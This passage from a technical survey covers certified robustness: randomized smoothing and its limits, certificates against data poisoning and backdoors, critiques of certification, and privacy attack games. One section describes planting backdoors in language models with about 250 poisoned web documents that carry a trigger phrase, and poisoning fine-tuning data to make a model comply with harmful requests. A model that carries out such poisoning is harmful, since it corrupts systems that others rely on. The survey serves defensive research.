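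By the same argument, the runner-up's share rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Label $A$ stays ahead as long as its minimum share exceeds the runner-up's maximum, and solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives the formula for $R$. In the example with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, an attack of length 0.5 leaves $A$ with at least 61% of the vote. At a length of 0.64, the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

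No method that uses only the two shares can certify a larger radius, because the worst case, a linear classifier, changes its label just beyond $R$. For a particular network, however, the certified radius may be much smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, although the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

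The proof also requires the vote shares to include every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies on which the network is unsure and take the vote among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that using shares of the remaining votes in the formula can produce a false certificate. Their example has one input value, $\sigma = 1$, and a filter that keeps only noisy values below $-1$, labelled 0, or above 1, labelled 1. At $x = -0.1$, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, which would give a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at zero, 0.1 away. Dividing by all the copies, including the discarded ones, corrects the error: the shares become 18.4% and 13.6%, and the formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found real label changes inside radii computed from the remaining votes alone in a published system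 with a confidence filter.

### What sampling costs

Suppose that all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. The true share could still be slightly below 1. If it were $p$, the chance of $n$ unanimous votes would be $p^n$, so the lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance equals $\alpha$:

$$\underline{p_A} = \alpha^{1/n} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993.$$

Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.81$, the radius with $\sigma = 0.5$ is about 1.9. No image can get a larger radius with this many samples, even if the smoothed prediction never changes.

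The ceiling exists because even 100,000 unanimous votes can't rule out a dissenting share of 7 in 100,000. Since a bell curve has very thin tails, ruling out a smaller share takes many more votes but adds little to the radius. Raising the ceiling from $3.81\sigma$ to $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million samples. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one image with 100,000 samples took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that speed, 24 million samples would take over seven hours for one ImageNet image. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this would raise the largest possible radius from 1.9 to 2.5.

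More noise raises the ceiling on the certified radius without extra samples but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a network with $\sigma = 0.25$ had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, but could not certify a radius of 1 for any image. With $\sigma = 1$, certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that if a class occupies a small or narrow region, strong noise moves most noisy copies of an image out of it, and the certified radius eventually falls to zero. In its experiments, the average radius stopped growing somewhere between $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$.

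Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster. Using 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet picture. With this setting, the classifier was right on 65% of the pictures and abstained on 12%. It abstains when the leading labels are nearly tied, which an attacker can exploit. A perturbation slightly shorter than the true robust radius may leave the correct label only just ahead, so the classifier abstains most of the time although its ideal prediction hasn't changed.

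### The limit for changes to every pixel

The theorem certifies an $\ell_2$ distance. As with Lipschitz networks, the matching $\ell_\infty$ radius for an image with $d$ values is $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller, so it becomes very small for large images. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 therefore gives an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $0.5/388$, or about 0.33/255, which is a third of the smallest change in a colour value that an ordinary image file can store.

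Covering the common ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255 would require an $\ell_2$ radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, certifying that radius requires $\sigma$ to be at least 1.6 even if the vote is unanimous, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other types of noise might suit other distances. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that this can't help much for $\ell_\infty$ if the noise is independent for each pixel value. For any symmetric, continuous noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p_A$ of at least ½, the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius that anyone can certify from the shares alone is at most

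$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right).$$

The proof considers a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the pixel values. As with the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker's changes add up while random noise mostly cancels. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so shifting each value by $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ moves the sum by one standard deviation. Real networks may not behave like this, but a certificate that assumes nothing about the network must also hold for those that do.

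With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit for ImageNet is 0.73/255. Gaussian noise gives 0.42/255, so no alternative could double it. Some alternatives are far worse. Kumar and colleagues show that if the noise added to each value is uniform between $-b$ and $b$, the $\ell_\infty$ radius is always below $2b/d$, which on ImageNet is less than 0.004/255 even with $b = 1$.

Noise that is correlated between pixels is not covered by this theorem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dealt with noise of every kind. Suppose the method must guarantee an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $e$ for every base classifier, at every image where the top two shares differ by more than $\Delta$. They proved that shifting the noise by any allowed perturbation can then change the probability of any event by at most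 $\Delta$, and that noise with this property must be large:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\|\eta\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{e^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}.$$

The average variance per pixel value therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of values. For ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 and a gap of 0.5, the inequality requires a typical noise level of at least 0.3, whereas Gaussian noise would need $\sigma = 9$. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an $\ell_2$ radius and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost optimal. This is true of how fast the noise must grow with image size, but in this example the theorem does not rule out a distribution with up to 30 times less noise than the Gaussian. A certificate that used information about the network's structure could avoid all these limits, but it would no longer work for every classifier.

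The $\ell_2$ radius doesn't shrink in this way. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on it that multiplies $5/\sqrt{d}$ by the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius grows like $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the two factors roughly cancel and leave a limit of about $5\sigma$. The certified radius is still far smaller than the distance the noise moves the image, as *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) emphasises. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves an ImageNet picture a distance of about 194, to certify a radius of at most 1.9. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, so developers can raise $\sigma$ along with the resolution.

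### Better votes through training and denoising

A network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added Gaussian noise. Later methods added adversarial attacks to this training, penalised inconsistent answers, or combined several networks.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead removed the noise before classification. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by predicting what a noisy picture looked like before someone added the noise. Diffusion models also shrink the picture as they add noise, so a picture at step $t$ is $\sqrt{a_t}\,x$ plus noise with variance $1-a_t$. To use the model as a denoiser, one finds the step at which

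$$\frac{1-a_t}{a_t} = \sigma^2,$$

multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{a_t}$, asks the model for its estimate of the clean image, and passes that to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier $f$, so the theorem applies unchanged.

These are certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, with the best noise level for each radius:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
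|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2019 | 16.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Training with noise, 2019 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Ensemble of noise-trained networks, 2022 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| Diffusion denoising, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Denoising helped most at small radii. At a radius of 3, which requires strong noise, it did worse than the ensemble. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model fills in details of the wrong object when little of the original picture remains. For the same reason, they use the model to estimate the clean picture in a single step. The usual procedure of many small steps adds fresh noise each time and produces a sharper picture, but often of a different object.

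Part of the improvement came from better classifiers with more training data. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the method certified 63.0% with a classifier pretrained on a large image collection and 55.7% with a smaller one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. After further training on denoised images, the smaller classifier reached 63.8%, so the additional data wasn't essential.

A year later, *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined a diffusion model with classifiers already trained for smoothing, and smoothed each denoised image a second time. It raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 to 53.0%, from a reported previous best of 36.0%.

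Smoothing is well ahead of Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, diffusion denoising has a certified accuracy of 54.3% and an ordinary accuracy of 77.1%, while the largest LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 22.4%. But LipNeXt needs only one pass through the network per image, and its certificate isn't subject to sampling error. For diffusion denoising, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 passes per image, each through both a diffusion model and a classifier.

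### Choosing the noise level for each image

A single $\sigma$ suits some images better than others, but letting a second network set $\sigma$ for each image can invalidate the certificate. The proof assumes the same noise around the original image and the attacked one, and the attacker's change could also alter the network's choice of $\sigma$.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the choice of noise level $\sigma$ only has to stay constant near the image being certified. They smooth the network that chooses $\sigma$, which gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which its choice can't change. Smoothing the classifier with the chosen noise level gives a second radius $R_c$, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. Each part fails with probability at most $\alpha/2$, so the total error rate is still at most $\alpha$. The proofs are computer-checked.

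The table lists ImageNet accuracies in per cent, with 10,000 samples per noise level. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the image.

| Noise level | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Always 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
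| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The reported gains over Multiscale are relative, so the 17.1% gain at a radius of 1 is 7.0 percentage points. The new method also doesn't beat the best fixed noise level at any radius in the table, even though Sun and colleagues trained its classifier further but not the fixed-noise ones. Its advantage is that one system covers both small and large radii. Someone who knows in advance which radius matters would do better with a fixed $\sigma$. Standard smoothing is also faster, taking 14.1 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 compared with 22.6 for the new method.

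### Faster certification

Some methods save time by stopping sampling as soon as the votes are clear enough, using statistical bounds that stay valid as new samples arrive. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, Voráček's, in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. The method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with nearly the same certified accuracy.

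Their own method is faster still, at 0.7 and 10.8 seconds. It runs the network on the clean image, approximates the network near that image with a linear function, and calculates how noise would spread the class scores. It then draws samples from a simple probability distribution fitted to the result, so it never classifies a noisy image.

The reported accuracies are too high to be certificates for the network itself. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and no noise in training, the method certifies 81.1% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5. When Lin and colleagues applied standard smoothing to a network trained without noise, it was right on only 8.4% of images before any attack, so the 81.1% can't describe the smoothed network. It can't describe the unsmoothed network either, because attacks of length 0.5 often reduce the accuracy of such networks to nearly zero, as Carlini and colleagues note. The radius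 therefore applies to the linear approximation of the network. That approximation may be accurate for tiny changes, but noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) has a similar problem. It trains a second network to predict the votes, and in its own error analysis, the predicted radius was too large for about a fifth of test images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation and have a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over images rather than for each image.

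### Average certified radius

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for any misclassified image. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using this metric. Of the 13 papers they surveyed from leading conferences, seven claimed the best results to date based on this average alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

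A classifier that always gives the same answer wins every vote unanimously, so its radius on the images it gets right is limited only by the number of samples. Sun and colleagues compare it with a useful classifier that gets 90% of the votes right on every image. With two equally common classes and $\sigma = 1$, the averages are:

| Samples per image | Constant classifier | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
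| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of samples grows. Beyond 200 samples, the constant classifier stays ahead, because the useful one cannot exceed 1.28. The example is less alarming for CIFAR-10, because with ten classes, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 samples, a constant classifier would average about 0.19, well below the 0.56 of a network trained with plain noise.

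The average's bias towards easy images matters more in practice. The radius grows steeply as $p_A$ approaches 1. With $\sigma = 1$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another image, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing. A developer can therefore get a high average by perfecting the easy images and neglecting the hard ones.

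Published training methods seem to raise the average radius by favoring easy images over hard ones. On CIFAR-10, they beat plain noise training on average radius, but they had lower vote shares on hard images and were less accurate without an attack. Sun and colleagues then deliberately biased plain noise training toward easy images by discarding the hard ones partway through and giving the easy ones more weight. They also pushed the vote shares of easy images even closer to 1. Together, these changes produced the highest average radius yet reported on CIFAR-10.

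They recommend publishing the distribution of $p_A$ over the test images instead. For a given $\sigma$, readers can use it to calculate certified accuracy at any radius and for any number of samples, and to see how many images have a $p_A$ too low to certify.

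## What certificates cover and what they leave out

A certified accuracy of 70% is a stronger claim than a robust accuracy of 70% because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, though it still covers less than it seems to.

### What would refute each claim

Jung and Szyller point out that one adversarial example inside a certified radius refutes the certificate. A claim of 70% robust accuracy could still be true, because it allows for failures on the other 30% of images.

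| | Adversarial training | Certificate from bounds | Certificate from smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tested attacks failed on this share of images | No change within the budget alters this image's label | The same, with an error rate of usually 0.1% per image |
| What counts against it | A stronger attack, which lowers the figure | One successful change within the budget | More successful changes within the radius than the error rate allows |
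| Attackers covered | Those who do no better than the tested attacks | Everyone who stays within the budget | Everyone who stays within the radius |
| Main costs | About nine times the usual training computation, and some ordinary accuracy | More ordinary accuracy, and up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image | 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per certified image |

With an error rate of 0.1%, certifying 10,000 images by smoothing may produce about ten false certificates, so a single counterexample could be due to chance.

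Jung and Szyller also attacked one certified defence of each type, using images they had deliberately mislabelled in training. The certified radii of these images were five to seven times smaller than those of ordinary images, but no attack succeeded within a certified radius. Certificates can still fail in practice if the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Jung and Szyller cite earlier work in which rounding errors led to violations an attacker could exploit.

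### Accuracy on the same data and budget

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained the same seven-layer network with and without certification as a goal. The table gives their results in per cent, where "Attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Adversarial training: ordinary | Adversarial training: attacked | Certified training: ordinary | Certified training: attacked | Certified training: proved |
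|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

The table has no column for the share of images on which a verifier could prove the adversarially trained networks robust. Melis and colleagues put that share at about zero because, as in the test by Mao and colleagues, the verifier failed on all of the first ten images. That is a small sample, and even if a quarter of all images were provable, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in 18.

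On the handwritten-digit test images, the certified network is certainly more robust than the other network. Its accuracy under attack is provably at least 93.98%, while the other network's is at most 93.83%.

The comparison is less certain on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The certified network's worst-case accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%. The adversarially trained network's is at most 41.99% and could be much lower. An attack that lowered it by another six or seven points would reverse the order. That seems unlikely, since the figures for plain adversarial training have held up well for years. The adversarially trained network is also 20 points more accurate on unaltered images.

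Larger networks widen the gap. RobustBench's leading model for this budget has 73.71% robust and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. The best certified network that Melis and colleagues list is SortNet, which has a bounded Lipschitz constant and reaches 40.39% certified and 54.84% ordinary accuracy. The RobustBench model had far more parameters and training images, so the training method accounts for only part of the difference.

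Two recent methods try to narrow the gap by having the certified network imitate an adversarially trained one. In De Palma (2026), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, it imitates the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues use only the teacher's output probabilities. Their loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

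where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, $\delta$ is a perturbation found by PGD, and $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the certified loss from interval bounds. The student has to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. At 2/255, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 64.41% of MTL-IBP to 65.08%. De Palma concedes that the best certified networks still offer a worse balance of robustness and accuracy than adversarially trained ones.

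### Certificates against poisoned training data

A certificate can also cover changes to the training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that works with any type of classifier:

1. Sort the training records into $k$ parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that looks only at the record itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder.
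2. Train one network on each part, with a fixed order and a fixed random seed, so that the same part always produces the same network.
3. Let the networks vote on each new input.

An inserted or removed record changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winning label has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, the label therefore survives any

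$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions and removals. (If the runner-up would win a tie, one first subtracts 1 from the lead.) With 150 votes against 61, the lead is 89 and $\rho$ is 44. Even if 44 networks switch sides, the label still wins by 106 to 105. Altering a record amounts to removing it and inserting another, so the same certificate covers 22 altered records. There is no sampling error, and nothing in the argument depends on what the inserted records contain.

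The drawback is that each network sees only a small part of the data. In this table, the last column is the number of insertions and removals at which certified accuracy is 50%:

| Dataset | Networks | Average accuracy of one network (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Certified insertions and removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |
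| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94 | 89.20 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |

A certificate from $k$ networks cannot exceed $k/2$, so a large certificate needs many networks. But dividing CIFAR-10 among 250 networks leaves each with only 200 images, and the networks disagree so often that the certificates shrink. To cover the 101 dictionary emails that ruined SpamBayes, a company would need at least 202 filters, each trained on about 50 of the 10,000 messages.

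These figures are pessimistic in one respect. Levine and Feizi let the attacker choose a different set of poisoned records for each test image, whereas a real attacker has to poison the training data once for all of them.

A narrower threat model allows much larger certificates. If the attacker can change labels but not images, each network can learn from all the images without their labels and use only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels, with an accuracy of 89.02%.

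*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains better certificates by using each record to train several networks. Further gains may be small. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean records to predict accurately, the maximum number of poisoned records that a training set of $N$ records can tolerate is proportional to $N/n$. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit, because a training set can be split into $N/n$ parts of $n$ records each. The conjecture has not been proved in general.

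### Backdoors

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that trains a model to misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Ordinary test inputs don't contain the trigger, so they don't reveal the problem. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that partitioning covers backdoors too. The certificate for an image with a trigger guarantees that the image gets the same label the vote would have given it without the poisoned records. It doesn't help if the trigger also makes networks trained on clean data mislabel the image.

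*RAB* (2020) applies randomised smoothing to the training set. The developer adds random noise to all the training images, trains a network on them and repeats this many times. The networks then vote on the label. The certificate covers changes up to a total $\ell_2$ size. Levine and Feizi criticised an early version for measuring this size over every pixel of every training image combined. On 13,007 images of handwritten digits, its largest certificate was equivalent to changing two pixels. RAB does better as an empirical defence. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, it gave the right label to around 40% of the inputs with triggers that had fooled an undefended model. The percentage it certifies cannot be higher than this.

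*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies predictions against backdoors in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server combines the results. Any participant could plant a backdoor. During training, the server limits the size of the model's parameters and adds noise to them. At test time, CRFL makes many noisy copies of the finished model and takes a vote on each input's label. Each input gets a radius, and its label stays the same if the backdoor's magnitude is below that radius. The radius depends on the number of attackers, the share of their data that they poison and the length of training.

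*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a stronger backdoor attack. CRFL could stop the attack when the noise was large enough for the certified radius to cover the whole trigger, but this required a "huge sacrifice on accuracy".

### How the certified sizes compare with a real attack

Language models learn from text collected from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean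 text as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the training data hardly does. Levine and Feizi's certificate for CIFAR-10 covers nine records, far too few against an attack that uses 250 documents. This is true even though nine records are 0.018% of CIFAR-10, a share about a hundred times larger than the 0.00016% that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training text. The 509 records certified for handwritten digits are enough, but only on a task so easy that a vote among networks trained on 20 images each works well.

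Certifying a language model against 250 inserted documents by partitioning would take at least 500 models, all in agreement. The 13-billion-parameter model learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so each of the 500 would get 520 million tokens. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest one they tested.

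Their result is also mildly good news for this approach. If attackers need a fixed number of documents, 500 parts remain enough as the dataset grows, and each part gets larger. The number of parts would have to grow with the dataset if attackers needed a fixed share of it. But nothing stops an attacker from publishing 2,000 documents instead of 250, and the experiments don't establish how many a subtler backdoor would need.

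### The case against relying on certificates

In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue from four premises that certificates aren't ready to protect real systems.

**A certificate may protect a wrong answer.** It guarantees that a label won't change, even if the label is wrong. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that attackers can cause this deliberately. The attack makes large but smooth changes to an image, mostly to its brightness, that people barely notice. These move the image deep into the region of a wrong class, where nearly all its noisy copies get the same wrong label. One altered ImageNet picture got a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii on average than natural ones at all four noise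 levels. On ImageNet, they had larger average radii at only one of three noise levels, though the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes.

Certified accuracy counts an image only if its predicted label is both correct and certified, so certified mistakes don't inflate published benchmark figures. This works because the correct labels are known for benchmarks. The user of a deployed system sees a label and a radius, and can't tell from them whether the label is correct.

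**A certificate does not reveal an attack.** Suppose a picture has a certified radius of 0.5, meaning that every picture within that distance gets the same label. If an attacker made this picture by changing an original by less than 0.5, the attack did not change the label. But if the attacker made a larger change, the certificate gives no protection. Ghiasi and colleagues concede that the certificates in their experiments were still technically correct, because the changes exceeded the certified radius.

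A defender can rely on a certificate only by assuming a limit on how far the attacker can change a picture. Even then, an attacker can shrink the certified radius without changing the label. If the original picture has a certified radius of 0.6 and the attacker moves it by 0.5, the picture that arrives may have a radius of only 0.1. A system that rejects every picture with a radius below 0.5 would reject this one even though its label is correct.

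**A certificate may help an attacker.** A certified radius shows which changes are too small to alter the model's prediction, so an attacker can skip them. In *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an attack that used this information produced the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10% smaller. The paper recommends keeping certificates and class probabilities secret.

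All these adversarial examples lay outside the certified regions, so they broke no guarantee. Hiding the certificates would help only against attackers without white-box access, since the others can compute them. By Kerckhoffs' principle, a defence that depends on such secrecy is weak anyway. Defenders can also use the attack. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example and an attack gives an upper bound, so a small gap between them shows that the certificate is nearly as large as it could be.

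People who hear that a system is "guaranteed" robust may wrongly conclude that it is secure. Specialists make similar mistakes. Ghiasi and colleagues first describe a certificate as a guarantee "that the input is not adversarially manipulated", then give the narrower definition. Their own attack disproves the first description. Sun and colleagues found researchers ranking defences by average radius, a measure on which a useless classifier can score highest.

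This premise is a good reason to describe certificates more carefully, but a weak argument against computing them. A developer could tell users that the label may be wrong but would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 2/255. But few buyers of a spam filter or a medical scanner would know how to use that information, and the position paper also says that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

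### Text and language models

Distance is a convenient but poor measure of meaning for images, and text has no agreed equivalent. Edit distance counts the characters or words inserted, deleted or replaced. "We can now ship" is one letter away from "we can not ship", so a certificate that covered both would force a model to treat them alike. Yet a paraphrase may change every word and keep the meaning. A certificate would also have to allow many edits, since Lowd and Meek's spammer added as many as 150 words.

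One solution is to allow only changes that certainly preserve meaning. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about computer programs, such as whether the code contains a defect. The attacker may only rename identifiers, the names that a programmer gives to variables and functions. Renaming them consistently doesn't affect what the program does, but it can fool a model. In one example, the model CodeBERT stopped recognising a defect after an attacker renamed two identifiers.

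The defence ENBECOME is a form of smoothing. It makes many copies of the program, changes random characters in 90% of the identifiers in each copy, and takes a vote among the model's answers. The certificate guarantees that no renaming of up to $r$ identifiers can change the answer. The average $r$ is 1.63, so a typical certificate covers one or two renamed identifiers, in programs that may contain dozens. It doesn't cover other edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as adding a line that does nothing. The defence did better in tests than the proof guarantees, reducing the average success rate of attacks on defect detection from 42.43% to 9.74%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

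Another way is to count altered examples and ignore how much each one changed, as Levine and Feizi do. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies this to classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. A user supplies a few labelled pictures of each class, and the classifier compares a new picture with these and with the written class names. An attacker may replace up to $T$ of the labelled pictures with anything.

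The method limits an attacker's influence by discarding the most extreme distances before averaging. Suppose the new picture's distances to the five examples of one class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Without the largest and the smallest, the average is 3. An attacker who replaces one example can lower the average to 2 or raise it to 4 at most. If a rival class has distances of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, its average is 6, and replacing one example can lower it only to 5. The first class therefore stays closer whichever example the attacker replaces. On Tiered-ImageNet, a standard dataset for this task, the method certified 92% of test pictures against three replaced examples, compared with 70% for an earlier method. The basic certificate doesn't cover changes to the test picture. It also takes CLIP itself as given, so it doesn't cover a backdoor from CLIP's original training.

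Both certificates apply to models that choose from a fixed list of answers. A chatbot has no such list, and two replies can differ in every sentence without either being wrong. Certifying a chatbot would first require choosing a property of the reply that a program can check, such as whether the reply contains a customer's password. Counting altered documents would be easier to apply here than measuring changes to a sentence, since a document is either altered or not. The certificate would then guarantee that one property against an attacker who controls only a few of the documents the chatbot reads.

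## Privacy as a game and as a guarantee

A certificate against poisoning limits how far a few training records can change a prediction. Privacy researchers want a similar limit because nobody can learn much about a person's record by studying a model that would have been nearly the same without it.

Locking up the training data isn't enough to protect privacy, because the trained model also contains information about it. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguish patterns that hold for the whole population, which a useful model has to reveal, from information specific to one person's data. For example, a company's spam filter should treat invoices as legitimate mail, but an outsider shouldn't be able to use it to find out that the company received a particular invoice.

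### The membership inference game

Researchers measure this kind of leak with a game between a defender and an attacker:

1. The defender collects a training set and sets aside one further record, $z$.
2. The defender tosses a fair coin. On heads, $z$ joins the training set, and on tails it stays out.
3. The defender trains a model.
4. The attacker receives $z$ and access to the model, and guesses how the coin landed.

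An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time. The advantage measures the improvement on that:

$$\text{Adv} = 2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. An attacker with an advantage of 0 does no better than guessing, and one with an advantage of 1 makes no mistakes.

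Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected many versions of this game and found that small differences in the rules can change the result substantially. If the defender draws $z$ at random, the game measures the average person's risk. If the attacker chooses $z$, it measures the worst case, which is typically an unusual record. A careless rule can produce an advantage without any leak. Suppose half of all emails are copies of one newsletter, and the defender picks non-members only from messages that don't occur in the training set. The newsletter is then almost always a member, and an attacker who knows this gets an advantage of about one half without looking at the model.

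In four related games, the attacker has other goals. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and guesses the rest, such as a patient's diagnosis. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover a whole record. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women. In the distinguishing game, the attacker chooses two training sets that differ in one record and guesses which set the defender used.

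Salem and colleagues worked out which kinds of protection imply others. A model that resists the distinguishing game also resists membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction, because the attacker in that game has the most knowledge and control. Resisting membership inference doesn't guarantee resistance to reconstruction, even though recovering a record seems harder than recognising it, because the usual reconstruction game gives the attacker every other training record and the usual membership game doesn't. Resistance to property inference neither implies nor follows from resistance to the other attacks, so a model can protect every individual and still reveal the proportion of women in its training data.

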